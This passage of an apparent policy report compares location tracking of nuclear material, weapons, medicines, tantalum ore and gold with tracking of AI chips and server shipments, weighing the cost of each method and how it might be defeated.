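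Nuclear material is the best candidate for this kind of check because it is kept in relatively few containers, each important enough to monitor closely. The IAEA could adapt its electronic seals to respond to a landmark as a chip does. This would add little at storage sites that already have seals and cameras, but it could help during transport. Ordinary satellite tracking would also work outdoors, although someone could fake its signals.

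It is often easier to watch a weapons site than to track the weapons themselves. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to check that nobody was doing prohibited work there. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that some American military units had put radio tags in rifles to count them quickly, but simple tags work only at short range. A tag that could be read from farther away would need its own power, and soldiers wouldn't want a weapon that revealed their position. A tag on a portable missile would also need its own power, because the missile's electronics are normally off until someone prepares to fire it.

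Trackers make sense for large shipments of medicine. Pfizer put GPS-enabled temperature sensors in its boxes of Covid-19 vaccine. In 2013 New York police announced a plan to put decoy pill bottles with hidden trackers in pharmacies, so they could follow thieves to their stashes. The method resembles putting trackers in server shipments, and it works only while thieves can't tell which bottles are decoys. A $20 tracker would cost several times as much as an ordinary €2 box of tablets.

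A $20 tracker would add less than 1% to the price of a 50 kg sack of tantalum ore, which is worth about $2,500 at $50 per kilogram. But anyone who can move a plastic tag to another sack can also move a tracker, or swap the ore in the sack for ore from somewhere else. The tracker's cost would hardly matter for a gold bar worth $129,000, but a vault would block its signal much as a data centre does, and a thief would remove it before melting the bar.
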